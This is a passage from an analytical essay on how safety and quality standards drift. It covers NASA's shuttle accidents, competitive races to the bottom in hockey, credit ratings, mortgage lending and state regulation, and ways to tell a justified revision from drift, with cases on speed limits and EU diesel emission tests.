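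The engineers' limit of 53°F had itself come from an accepted deviation. It was the temperature of the previous year's cold flight, which had the worst blow-by yet seen between segments. Even the people who wanted to stop the launch were arguing against going colder than NASA had already flown, and Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying within that range.

The participants also looked only at flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. The rings on Challenger were at about 31°F. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, although both had the data.

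### Why each step looked reasonable

Vaughan sees the decision on the eve of the launch as the last in a long series of similar ones. In *System Effects*, she explains the series by the kinds of evidence that engineers received. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Other signs of danger appeared in conditions so unusual, such as the record cold of 1985, that nobody expected them to recur. Once damage became frequent, its regularity seemed to show that the joint was behaving as predicted.

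Vaughan adds two pressures from outside the working group. NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure money from Congress, and it stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers also depended on the project engineers for their information. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the division of work hid how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it.

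The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published a more general model in 1997. In it, people at work can vary what they do within three boundaries: the cost at which the organisation fails, the workload that staff will not bear, and the point at which accidents happen. Managers push work away from the first boundary and staff push it away from the second. Both pressures therefore move it towards the third, through small changes that each save some money or effort. Safety campaigns push back, but the other pressures remain when a campaign ends.

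Rasmussen also noted that decline is hard to see in well-protected systems, because when one defence fails the next one prevents any visible harm. On the April 1985 flight, for example, the primary ring never sealed, but the secondary ring held and the crew came home. NASA found out only because it recovered its boosters and took them apart, and most workplaces have no equivalent check. Rasmussen's model does not depend on anyone believing that the new way of working is safe, so it fits tired shift workers better than NASA's engineers, who wrote long justifications. The model predicts the direction of drift but not its speed, and a safe workplace may stay close to the boundary for years.

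### How this differs from Meadows' account

In Meadows' trap, people lower the standard after bad results because they stop expecting better. At NASA, the standard fell after good results because people grew more confident as each safe landing seemed to confirm that they had been right to accept the previous deviation. They also still remembered how things used to be. Thiokol's engineers could list every case of erosion since 1981, and did so for headquarters in August 1985.

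NASA also did not relax its stated standard. The rule that a system must survive a single failure remained in force from 1977, and the joint's official classification became more severe. Someone who read only those documents would have thought NASA had become more careful about the seals. The waivers, and the reasons given for them, lowered the standard that NASA applied in practice. Meadows' advice to keep standards absolute would have changed little, because NASA already had an absolute rule and an approved procedure for setting it aside.

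### Columbia, and why the lesson of 1986 did not hold

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken the heat protection on the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* describes how engineers had feared such damage early in the programme, since a thumbnail could mark some parts of the heat shield. The original specification ruled out debris from the tank. The tank shed foam anyway, but the shuttles returned, and staff came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, according to the board's *History As Cause* (2003). A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a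 piece of foam, discounted it as the probable cause and said, "We were comfortable with it."

NASA changed a great deal after 1986, according to Vaughan. The responsible managers moved or retired, engineers joined all levels of the flight reviews, and the agency built systems to track problems over time. It also promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle. The Commission had called for a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority. Safety staff at each centre still reported to the centre's director, and their funding came from the activities they were checking. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress later undid other reforms. Vaughan faults the Commission for blaming middle managers and procedures while leaving out the budgets that had put the managers under pressure. Replacing the managers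 did not help much, because their successors faced the same pressures.

The board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent confirmation, because she worked on its staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The history of foam strikes does not depend on her, however, and it follows the same course as that of the seals.

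### Is deviance visible only in hindsight?

After an accident, investigators know which problem to trace, but NASA's engineers did not know beforehand, because many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Vaughan herself stresses that erosion and foam looked like signals of danger only in retrospect. If everyone inside the organisation thought its conduct was normal, "deviance" may just be an outsider's word for a decision that turned out badly.

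This can largely be answered from NASA's own records, which contained an original expectation of no erosion, a later predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, and then a measurement of 0.171 inches. Anyone could have seen in the summer of 1985 that erosion had exceeded both the expectation and the prediction, without knowing what would happen in January. Some insiders did see it. Boisjoly warned Thiokol in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between segments could cost lives, and Ray had objected to the design eight years earlier.

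We know only in hindsight which deviations were fatal. Nobody has counted how many other anomalies NASA accepted over the same years without harm, so the Challenger and Columbia accidents are not enough to establish how often getting used to a deviation leads to disaster. A standard can also loosen because people have learned that the original was needlessly strict, which Feynman acknowledged might be true of the shuttle's turbine blades.

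### Did managers know the risk and take it?

Feynman compared the launch decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison. *Astronomy* quotes her as saying that the managers were as surprised as everyone else, "because they thought it was safe to fly". Boisjoly disagreed with her about the night before the launch. In *Ethical Decisions*, he calls the private meeting of Thiokol's managers an unethical way to decide.

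Good evidence supports Vaughan's view of the years before 1986. The headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver said people in the programme considered the boosters one of its least worrying parts. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He thought the managers might have been exaggerating for an audience, but we would also expect such a figure from people who had convinced themselves that the shuttle was safe.

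The night before the launch fits her account less well. The engineers had noticed the danger and said so, and the managers overrode them by demanding proof of failure that nobody could give. Stanley Reinartz of Marshall then decided not to tell the senior officials responsible for the launch about the objection. This need not mean that anyone knowingly risked the crew's lives, but a sincere belief that the launch was safe does not excuse managers from examining a specific warning. Following procedure is also a weak defence when the procedure includes a way to waive the rule.

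### What could stop it

If standards fall through waivers, the remedy is to take the power to grant them away from people whose schedules depend on them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on all waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

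Independent safety reviewers need their own sources of information. NASA had an outside safety panel before Challenger, but it visited only now and then and learned of problems only if the engineers had defined them as serious. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests. A technical authority that depended on the project's analysis would probably have accepted the figure of 0.090 inches too. Feynman's objection also suggests that people should treat damage beyond what the design allows as a failure until they understand its cause, however much of the part is left.

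Lund's testimony suggests that the burden of proof matters. An organisation can require whoever wants to proceed to show that it is safe, and can refuse to shift that duty under pressure. This costs money, since many ambiguous problems turn out to be harmless, and an agency that grounded its vehicle for each of them would rarely fly.

NASA did react differently to foam loss after 2003. When the tank shed a large piece on the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, the agency stopped flying for about a year. The shuttle then flew until 2011 without losing another crew. That is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because only 22 flights followed Columbia, and 87 had landed safely between the two accidents.

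## The view that rivals' conduct sets the standard

The reforms that investigators urged on NASA assume that an organisation can keep a high standard if its own people are free to insist on it. A business with competitors may not be able to, because an independent safety office will not bring back customers who leave for a cheaper firm that has let its standard slip.

On this view, falling standards are a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Competitors can see the standard falling, regret it, and still lower it, because anyone who stops will lose customers, staff or matches to the others. They need not be mistaken, unlike Meadows' drifting actor, which misjudges its own performance, or Vaughan's engineers, who came to believe that damaged seals were safe. If this view is right, appeals to conscience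 will fail even among conscientious people, and only a rule that binds every competitor will work.

### Why hockey players went without helmets

The best-known example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a brain injury that Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered from a hockey stick. *Newsweek* had asked why professionals still played without helmets. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared that opponents would mock them. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made everyone wear one, nobody would mind.

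Another player, Don Awrey, told the magazine that after seeing Green he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said. Schelling remarked that Boston television viewers knew he did not wear one. It is hard to think of a stronger appeal to self-interest than seeing that injury, but it did not get Awrey to wear a helmet.

Schelling treated wearing a helmet as one of many choices with effects on other people, which economists call externalities. A player without a helmet sees and moves slightly better, which puts his opponents at a disadvantage. If all the players take their helmets off, the advantages cancel out and only the extra injuries remain. Game theorists call the two-person version of this a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better with the selfish choice whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither made it.

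According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), published after Schelling won the Nobel prize in economics, players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. That would fit the anonymous player's remark to *Newsweek*, but the column gives no date or count for any such vote, so the remark is better evidence.

The hockey helmet story explains why players could not raise a standard one at a time. It does not describe a standard falling, because players had never all worn helmets and then stopped. For competition to lower a standard, something has to start the decline, such as a new competitor or a sudden rise in demand.

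### Two firms that watch each other

This invented example shows how such a fall could go. Two firms sell the same service, and each performs 10 points below its own standard. Each sets its standard halfway between a fixed 100 and the other firm's performance. Both start with a standard of 100, so both perform at 90. Each then sees the other at 90 and lowers its standard to 95, so both perform at 85. Their performance falls to 82.5 in the next round and eventually settles at 80.

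In the one-actor model, an organisation that gave half weight to its own past performance also ended up at 80, but it could have stopped the decline by ignoring its past. Here, A has to do something about B to stop the decline.

Suppose A goes back to a standard of 100 and stays there. It performs at 90. B now has a better rival to compare itself with, so it sets its standard at 95 and performs at 85. A has recovered all 10 points it lost and has raised B halfway back.

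That result depends on A keeping its customers. Suppose the better service costs more to provide, customers cannot tell the difference, and A loses 5% of them to B every month. A has 54% of its customers after a year and 29% after two. If A then closes and a newcomer that follows the usual rule takes its place, B and the newcomer drift back to 80, and B's customers lose the 5 points they gained from A's better service.

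| What the firms do | Firm A performs at | Firm B performs at |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives half weight to the other | 80 | 80 |
| A holds its standard at 100 and survives | 90 | 85 |
| A holds at 100, fails, and a newcomer replaces it | 80 (the newcomer) | 80 |
| A rule holds both at 100 | 90 | 90 |

Managers at A who foresee this have little reason to maintain their standards. Those who do so anyway out of principle will leave the market, and the remaining firms will be the ones that lowered their standards to match their rivals'. The strongest argument against exhortation is that it can change what individual managers do without changing the market, because competition removes the managers it persuades.

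A lone firm also has less influence when it has more rivals. In a market of ten firms, each of which looks at the average of the other nine, one firm that holds at 100 lifts the others only from 80 to 81. A lone firm has more influence where two firms copy each other closely, provided it can survive holding out. If A and B each gave three-quarters of the weight to the other, they would settle at 60, and if A alone held at 100, B would rise to 82.5.

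The disagreement about lone action therefore depends on what happens in a particular market when one actor keeps to its standard, namely whether it loses its place and whether its rivals raise their standards. The illustration assumes that the rivals do raise theirs.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business. A third, Fitch, expanded in the 1990s through new management and mergers. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

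Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch's share of ratings grew more in some industries than in others. In real estate it rose from an average of 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition affects how strictly agencies grade, grades from the two older agencies should have changed more in industries like real estate. Becker and Milbourn compared industries year by year and removed trends common to all industries.

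Ratings rose where Fitch's share grew. Where that share was 14 percentage points larger, a typical difference in the data, S&P's ratings of companies were 0.19 steps higher, as if one company in five had moved up a single step, say from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and allowed for their finances, the effect shrank to one company in nine and was statistically weaker. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

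The grades became less informative as well as higher, which suggests that the agencies were not simply correcting earlier harshness. Investors normally accept lower interest on a better-rated bond, and this link was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low. In one version of the test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade, the level that many investors require, were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. If ratings carried no information, the figure would be one.

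Part of the explanation is that the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings, and they want high grades whether or not the grades are accurate. Investors use the ratings free. The agencies originally charged investors, but they switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying made ratings easy to pass on.

Concern for its reputation restrains an agency, but only slowly. An agency may grade a bond ten or twenty years before it matures, so a generous grade brings goodwill now, while any embarrassment comes much later. An agency that expects to dominate the market for decades has reason to protect its name. Becker and Milbourn conclude that a strong third competitor probably reduced the future business that a good name would bring, and with it the reason to protect that name. Unlike the two-firm illustration, this explanation does not require Moody's and S&P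 to have copied Fitch. Fitch did grade the same bonds about 0.2 steps higher, however, so companies had a slightly more generous agency to compare them with.

The older agencies had made much the same argument. According to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise quality. The essay also quotes a complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high grades and investors do not want downgrades. The head of a dominant company has an interest in saying that competition does harm, so the memorandum is weak evidence without the data.

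Becker and Milbourn present evidence against other explanations. Fitch did not grow faster in industries that were borrowing more or earning more. Companies also could not have raised the average by discarding harsh grades, because Moody's and S&P publish ratings of nearly all taxable US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Companies that went to Fitch tended to have lower grades from the other two agencies, which would bias the comparison against the result.

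However, average company ratings in the sample fell slightly over the period, so the agencies became more generous only relative to their ratings in other industries. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the corporate bond market, and in its results the link depended on how the analysis allowed for differences between industries. The original study also leaves out mortgage securities, whose ratings did the most damage in the financial crisis, because Fitch was already strong in that market and no comparable change took place.

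### Mortgage lending where new lenders arrived

Subprime mortgages are loans to people with weak credit records. During the boom that led to the financial crisis, annual subprime lending almost tripled between 2000 and 2006, and the subprime share of new mortgages rose from 9% to 20%.

*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) uses the records of individual loan applications that US law requires most urban lenders to report, covering 387 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006. It measures lending standards mainly by the denial rate, the proportion of applications that lenders turned down. On average, subprime lenders turned down half of their applicants and other lenders 18%.

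Subprime lenders refused fewer people where applications grew faster and where more lenders competed. The denial rate was 3 percentage points lower for a typical difference in the number of competitors, and 4 points lower for a typical difference in the number of applications. In the ordinary mortgage market, the number of competitors had no detectable effect on denials.

The most direct test of rivalry looked only at incumbents, the lenders already working in an area. Where newcomers took a larger share of subprime applications, incumbents turned down fewer people. Dell'Ariccia and his co-authors interpreted this as a sign that local lenders had to cut their standards to keep up with national firms that could borrow more cheaply. Newcomers paid interest equal to 2.7% of their liabilities, against 2.9% for incumbents. The researchers also checked whether strict incumbents had attracted newcomers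 by leaving many borrowers unserved, and found almost no relationship between past denial rates and entry.

Competition can make lenders stricter. Each additional lender gives unreliable borrowers another chance after a refusal, so every lender sees more applicants whom others have turned away, and a careful lender should become stricter. When the economists pooled all types of mortgage, they found that incumbents refused more people where new lenders had arrived. A boom weakens this caution because it brings in many first-time applicants. Any one applicant is then less likely to have been refused elsewhere, so thorough checks are less worthwhile.

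The three economists gave newcomers less weight as they revised the paper. In an early draft, Dell'ariccia, Laeven and Igan (2008) wrote that large new lenders had triggered the decline in incumbents' standards. In the 2009 version, they wrote that newcomers had contributed to it. In the summary of the journal article, Dell'ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) attributed the decline to growth in demand for loans and did not mention newcomers. They may have left newcomers out only to save space, but the finding about newcomers is less secure than the finding about the boom.

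A falling denial rate is also an imperfect sign of a falling standard, because applicants might have become more creditworthy. The economists allowed for applicants' incomes and loan sizes but had no credit scores. They also found that loans grew larger relative to borrowers' incomes, and that late payments later rose most where lending had expanded fastest, which makes a real loosening more likely. They did not call the whole change harmful, since some borrowers who would once have been refused presumably kept up the payments.

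### States competing for industry

Governments also compete for industry. A state that enforces pollution rules strictly may lose a factory to a neighbour that does not, and the neighbour may then relax its enforcement further to attract another. Lawyers and economists call this a race to the bottom.

In a race to the bottom, the response to competitors should be one-sided, because a state that is stricter than its competitors has a reason to ease off, but a laxer one has no reason to tighten. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that the gap between a state's enforcement of surface-mining rules and that of its regional competitors affected its later enforcement. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, extended the work to 35 years of enforcement, added air pollution, and found the one-sided response in both fields.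 In mining it was stronger under Republican presidents.

In the two-firm illustration, B rose to 85 because A had risen to 90. If B behaved like these states, it would stay at 80, and A would have raised only its own level.

The states were enforcing federal rules, so the stated standard was national. States that competed by enforcing the rules less strictly lowered the standard in use, and companies could benefit without any legislature voting to allow more pollution. Some states have also passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) traces the spread of these laws and attributes it to economic competition between states. The federal minimum keeps states from setting weaker standards, but in states with these laws it is also the strictest standard the agencies can set.

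The evidence is weaker for the theory's prediction that the states most exposed to economic competition will respond most strongly to their competitors, since overall they have not done so. A state that responds to a neighbour also need not slide to the bottom, because it might trim its inspections a little and stop there.

The legal scholar Richard Revesz disputed the theory itself in the early 1990s. A state that accepts more pollution in exchange for jobs may be giving its residents a bargain they want, much as a town might accept a noisy airport. A federal limit would then override their choice, and states that could no longer compete on pollution might instead cut taxes or weaken workplace rules. This is a good objection when the same people get the jobs and breathe the smoke, but it fails when the smoke drifts across the border or the jobs go to people who live far from those beside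 the mine.

### When competition raises standards

The political scientist David Vogel named the opposite pattern the "California effect". Federal law allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and later allowed other states to adopt California's limits. The California market was too large for carmakers to give up. Once they had designed cars to meet California's rules, they had less reason to resist the same rules elsewhere, and might even welcome them because they would burden competitors who had not yet adapted. Other governments could therefore tighten their rules at little cost to their own industries.

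California was in the position of firm A, but its market was too big for carmakers to abandon. Its exhaust limits also applied to every car sold there, wherever it was built, so carmakers could not avoid them by moving factories. A rule on surface mining applies only to mines inside the state, and a company can avoid it by investing somewhere else. A large market can raise standards elsewhere through what it agrees to buy, but it has much less power over how other places produce things that never reach its customers.

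Competition also improves quality when the people who pay can judge it reasonably soon. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that share analysts' forecasts improved with competition. Investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and find out within months whether they were right. With a bond rating, by contrast, the borrower pays, and the rating may not be tested for a decade. In a market like the analysts', firm A would gain customers by holding at 100, and B would have to follow.

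More competitors can make ratings better or worse. When S&P began rating insurance companies, which only A.M. Best had rated before, the ratings became more informative, according to another study that Becker and Milbourn cite. In a market that already had two strong agencies, though, adding a third seems to have made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation restrains agencies best when competition is modest. Because the comparison is between two different markets, it cannot show the point at which more competition starts to lower quality, and insurers' customers may simply be better at noticing bad ratings.

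Visibility helps only if people reward the quality they can see. Everyone in a hockey arena could see who was wearing a helmet, but spectators had come to see goals, and the people who might have rewarded a player for wearing one had little to gain from his safety.

### Who wants the rule, and who has to obey it

Some hockey players wanted the league to make them wear helmets because they would suffer the head injuries themselves. With rating agencies and mortgage lenders, the harm fell more on others. A misleading grade mostly hurts investors. Many lenders sold their mortgages to other institutions within a year, and Dell'Ariccia and his co-authors found lower denial rates in areas where lenders sold more of them. When the harm falls on outsiders, competitors may be content with a low common standard, as long as none of them has to be the first to raise it. They won't ask for a rule, so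 it has to come from someone who speaks for the people harmed.

Attitudes to a common rule help show whether "everyone else does it" describes a trap or is an excuse. Someone who is trapped should want a rule that binds everybody, including himself. A company that blames competition for its conduct and then lobbies against such a rule shows that it prefers the lower standard, unless it objects to the rule for another reason, such as its cost or bad drafting.

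Rules do not always have to cover every competitor. Schelling worked out how many people must restrain themselves before they benefit from doing so, even if the rest carry on. Shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse gain from it once enough of them contribute, no matter how many others use the light free. Whalers who limit their catch, however, gain nothing if enough others keep hunting without limit. Most competition over standards resembles whaling, because customers can move to competitors outside the agreement. The claim that only universal rules work is therefore too strong in general but close to right for markets in which customers switch easily.

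Some rules need enforcement only at the start. Schelling distinguished choices that people will stick to once enough others have made them, such as driving on the same side of the road, from choices that they will always be tempted to abandon. Hockey helmets could be either kind. If players went without them mainly for fear of ridicule, that fear would vanish once everybody wore one, and the league could have dropped the rule after a few seasons. Schelling noted that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. But if helmets slowed players down, each player would take his off once the rule lapsed.

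An agreement among competitors can also serve them at everyone else's expense. Schelling noted that racketeers enforcing silence and conspirators organising a monopoly face the same problem of keeping members in line. Restricting the number of rating agencies might improve the quality of ratings, but it would also protect the profits of companies that already controlled over 90% of the market. Becker and Milbourn therefore advise regulators to weigh the costs of competition against its benefits, and do not recommend shutting newcomers out.

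When nobody can impose a rule on competitors, they can make their promises depend on one another. If A and B each promise to hold their standard at 100 for as long as the other does, and each can check, both perform at 90 and neither loses customers to the other. Some AI companies have written into their safety policies that what they will do depends on what their rivals do. Without a matching commitment from its rivals, such a company has only written down the rule that lowered A's and B's performance from 90 to 80.

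## The view that standards should be revised, and how to tell revision from drift

Organisations sometimes lower a standard because it was wrong from the start. On this view, they may be doing their job properly, and critics who treat every reduction as decay will end up defending arbitrary numbers. But anyone who holds this view has to explain how to tell a correction from drift.

### Why a standard might deserve to move

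The 40-year licence for US nuclear reactors shows how a guess can become a standard. Donn (2011), in the Associated Press article *AP Aging Nukes (Part-1)*, reports that Congress picked 40 years as a somewhat arbitrary compromise. Ivan Selin, who chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the early 1990s, described it as "some long period of time", chosen in the belief that nobody sane would run a plant for longer. When owners began asking for another 20 years, they could argue that the limit had never been based on safety findings. But engineers who had worked on the early reactors said they had designed parts to last 40 years, including the steel vessel that holds the fuel. Because the guess had become a design assumption, removing the limit raised technical questions that Congress had never considered.

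People who write rules for any new technology, including the safety policies of AI companies, have to guess in the same way. Research on decision-making also supports letting standards move. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people cannot compare every option, so they look for one that is good enough. Their standard rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are not. If it never fell, someone who wanted more than the market offered would search forever. Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which a firm's goal depends on its previous goal, its own past results and the results of comparable firms. In a 1992 study by Theresa Lant, teams playing a business simulation did adjust their targets to the gap between their previous targets and their results.

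Cyert and March's rule is close to the equation that produces endless decline in the smallest model of drift, yet they saw it as ordinary learning. Both readings can be right, because standards serve different purposes. A sales target is partly a forecast of what is possible, so missing it for two years is a reason to think that the target was wrong. A limit on exhaust fumes is meant to protect people's lungs, and a carmaker that exceeds it for two years has not shown that the fumes are harmless.

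Standards that nobody can meet also do harm. The participants in Barlas and Yasarcan's simulations gave up when a target looked hopeless, and people in real organisations may hide the shortfall instead. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. The case is a poor argument for a laxer limit, because Volkswagen could have fitted better exhaust treatment. Cheating shows that a limit is expensive to meet, not that it is impossible, and a regulator who relaxed limits whenever companies cheated would be rewarding them for it.

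People can also talk themselves into lowering a goal that was right. According to The Systems Thinker, managers under daily pressure may persuade themselves that the goal needed correcting, or that the organisation will return to it once "everything settles down". Outsiders can check a promise to return if it comes with a date, but it is harder to check whether the goal needed correcting.

### Five questions to ask about a change

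Suppose two water companies each raise their limit for a contaminant from 10 units to 15. The first raises it after doctors have followed people who drank the water for thirty years and found no harm below 40 units. The second raises it because its filters are wearing out and its readings have reached 14. The new limits are identical, so only the history of each decision shows which company is drifting.

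The most obvious test is whether new evidence about the harm or difficulty in complying prompted the change. The second company's readings are evidence about its filters, not about its customers' health. Cost can still be a legitimate reason to revise a standard. If new filters turn out to cost ten times what anyone expected, a town might sensibly accept slightly worse water and spend the money on its hospital. The company should then admit that it is accepting more harm to save money, whereas people whose standards are drifting usually claim there is no extra harm.

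It also matters who decided to change the standard and whether they gained from it. At NASA, the managers who waived the rule on seals also had a launch schedule to keep. But the people who understand an activity best tend to earn their living from it, so a regulator who ignored everyone with an interest would have few experts to ask. An interest is a reason to check someone's evidence more carefully, but it does not prove them wrong.

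A series of changes in the same direction can reveal drift that a single change would not. If the original limits were honest guesses, about half should turn out too strict and half too lax, so later corrections should go in both directions. Five lenient corrections in a row would then happen by chance one time in 32. However, many first standards are deliberately cautious, and most corrections to them will be lenient even if everyone is honest. To judge those corrections, people need to know how much of the original caution is left.

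The timing of a revision deserves the same suspicion, because a regulator who relaxes a limit just before someone would have broken it appears to be helping them avoid a violation. But sound revisions also tend to arrive when a limit is about to constrain someone, because hardly anyone pays for research on limits that have no practical effect.

The last question is whether anyone would choose the new level with today's knowledge and no old equipment to protect. No engineer designing a new shuttle joint in 1985 would have specified that hot gas could burn 0.090 inches off its seals. Regulators often answer this question when they write rules for new plants as well as old ones. If the rules differ, they should be able to explain why. Sometimes they can, just as a town may reasonably let an old house keep a staircase that would be too steep for a new one.

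The questions about evidence and about choosing afresh help to judge whether the new level is right. Self-interest, direction and timing indicate only how far to trust the people who chose it, so a change can look bad on all three and still be correct.

### Speed limits that follow the traffic

State law sets most speed limits in the United States. When engineers adjust the limit on a particular road, they usually measure how fast people drive in free-flowing traffic and find the 85th percentile speed, which 85% of drivers do not exceed. For years, federal guidance advised them to post a limit within 5 mph of that speed.

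The practice goes back to the late 1930s, according to the University of California's Institute of Transportation Studies. It was based on the assumption that 85% of drivers are careful enough not to go too fast for the conditions, and engineers were supposed to adjust the result to take account of crashes. There is a serious argument for it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Why NTSB is Calling for a Renewed Focus on Safety Over Speed* explains that large differences in speed between vehicles make crashes more likely. A low limit that a few drivers obey and most ignore might therefore be more dangerous than a higher one that nearly everyone obeys.

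In *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, warned of a cycle in which raising a speed limit to the 85th percentile speed may lead people to drive faster, which raises the 85th percentile speed and so justifies a higher limit at the next review. Speeds can also rise on roads outside the speed zone. The NTSB found no strong evidence that the 85th percentile speed is the one with the fewest crashes on all types of road.

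Between 2005 and 2014, 112,580 people died in crashes in which police recorded speed as a factor, or 31% of all road deaths. That total includes people driving within the limit but too fast for the conditions, and it does not separate out the deaths that resulted from raised limits.

How far the cycle runs depends on how strongly drivers respond to the sign. Suppose a hypothetical road has a limit of 30 mph and an 85th percentile speed of 40 mph. At each review, engineers set the limit to the 85th percentile speed they have just measured.

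| How much faster people drive for each extra 1 mph on the sign | 85th percentile speed once the limit is 40 | After the next review | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 mph | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| 0.5 mph | 45 | 47.5 | 50 |
| 1 mph | 50 | 60 | Keeps rising |

Critics of the NTSB think real roads belong near the top of this table. *National Speeding Ticket Board*, a motorists' rebuttal, quotes a federal report's statement that changes in posted speeds have little effect on how fast people drive. If that is right, the cycle stops after a single step. But the same finding undermines the case for raising the limit, because changing a sign that drivers ignore cannot make traffic more uniform and would mainly affect who gets a ticket.

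The 85th percentile rule does badly on the question about harm. Measured speeds are evidence about safety only if most drivers judge danger well, and UC ITS reports that drivers underestimate even their own speed, by about 10% at 70 mph. It also knows of no study showing that the 85th percentile speed is the safest choice. Drivers also have less reason to think about pedestrians, who suffer most in faster collisions.

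Self-interest hardly explains the rule, since the engineers who apply it gain nothing from a faster road. Drivers save some time, mostly on long rural trips according to the National Academies, but face higher running costs and more severe injuries. The speed limit can drift upwards even though nobody in charge of it gains, because engineers set it with a formula based on the behaviour it is supposed to restrain.

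Engineers cannot use the 85th percentile rule to set the limit on a road that has not opened, because there are no drivers' speeds to measure. They have to start from the road's curves, its junctions and the people who will live beside it. The NTSB wanted them to do much the same for existing roads. It recommended that the federal manual require engineers to consider crash history and other factors that had been optional, require them to check their results with software that takes crashes into account, and drop the advice to stay within 5 mph of the 85th percentile speed.

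The Federal Highway Administration, which publishes the manual, made part of this change in its December 2023 edition. It now advises engineers to treat the 85th percentile speed as one factor among several, and not to rely on it alone for main roads in cities and suburbs. It also advises them to look for trends in past speed studies, which could reveal that a road is caught in a cycle of rising speeds and limits.

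As a general method, the 85th percentile rule builds in drift because it bases speed limits on how fast people already drive. An increase under the rule can still be justified, for example on a straight rural road whose limit was set when cars had worse brakes, and the rule may happen to produce the right limit there.

### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

In 2007 the EU agreed on a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, under the rules known as Euro 6, for new diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Officials tested cars only in the laboratory, and many emitted far more on the road. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured 15 modern diesel cars and found that they averaged about seven times the limit.

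The EU therefore added a road test, using portable instruments fitted to the car. The European Commission set the limit for this test by multiplying the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor", as DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) explains. The factor was 2.1 at first, so a car could pass at 168 milligrams. The Commission planned to cut it to 1.5, or 120 milligrams, from 2020.

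According to the German broadcaster DW, the Commission argued that road tests had to allow for statistical and technical uncertainty. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* reports that the Commission also gave carmakers extra time after the industry lobbied for it. Members of the European Parliament could have blocked the change in 2016, but an objection by the Greens/EFA group failed to win the majority it needed, according to the group's *Ruling stops license to pollute* (2018).

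Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to clean up their own air, went to court and won in December 2018. The court ruled that the Commission had no power to amend the Euro 6 limits, according to the press release *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018). The judges did not accept technical difficulty as a sufficient argument, according to Global Fleet's *EU court says 110% NOx leniency for RDE test is illegal*. Tatì (2020), in *Cities’ Legal Actions in the EU*, likewise describes the factor as, in effect, a change to the limits. In January 2022, however, the EU's highest court set the ruling aside because the cities had no right to bring the case, which left open whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

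Whether the standard fell depends on the starting point. A limit of 168 milligrams is more than double the 80 in the law, but 70% below the 560 or so that seven times the limit implies. The Commission had loosened the stated standard, but it had also begun to enforce a limit where carmakers had previously faced none, so the standard in use became stricter.

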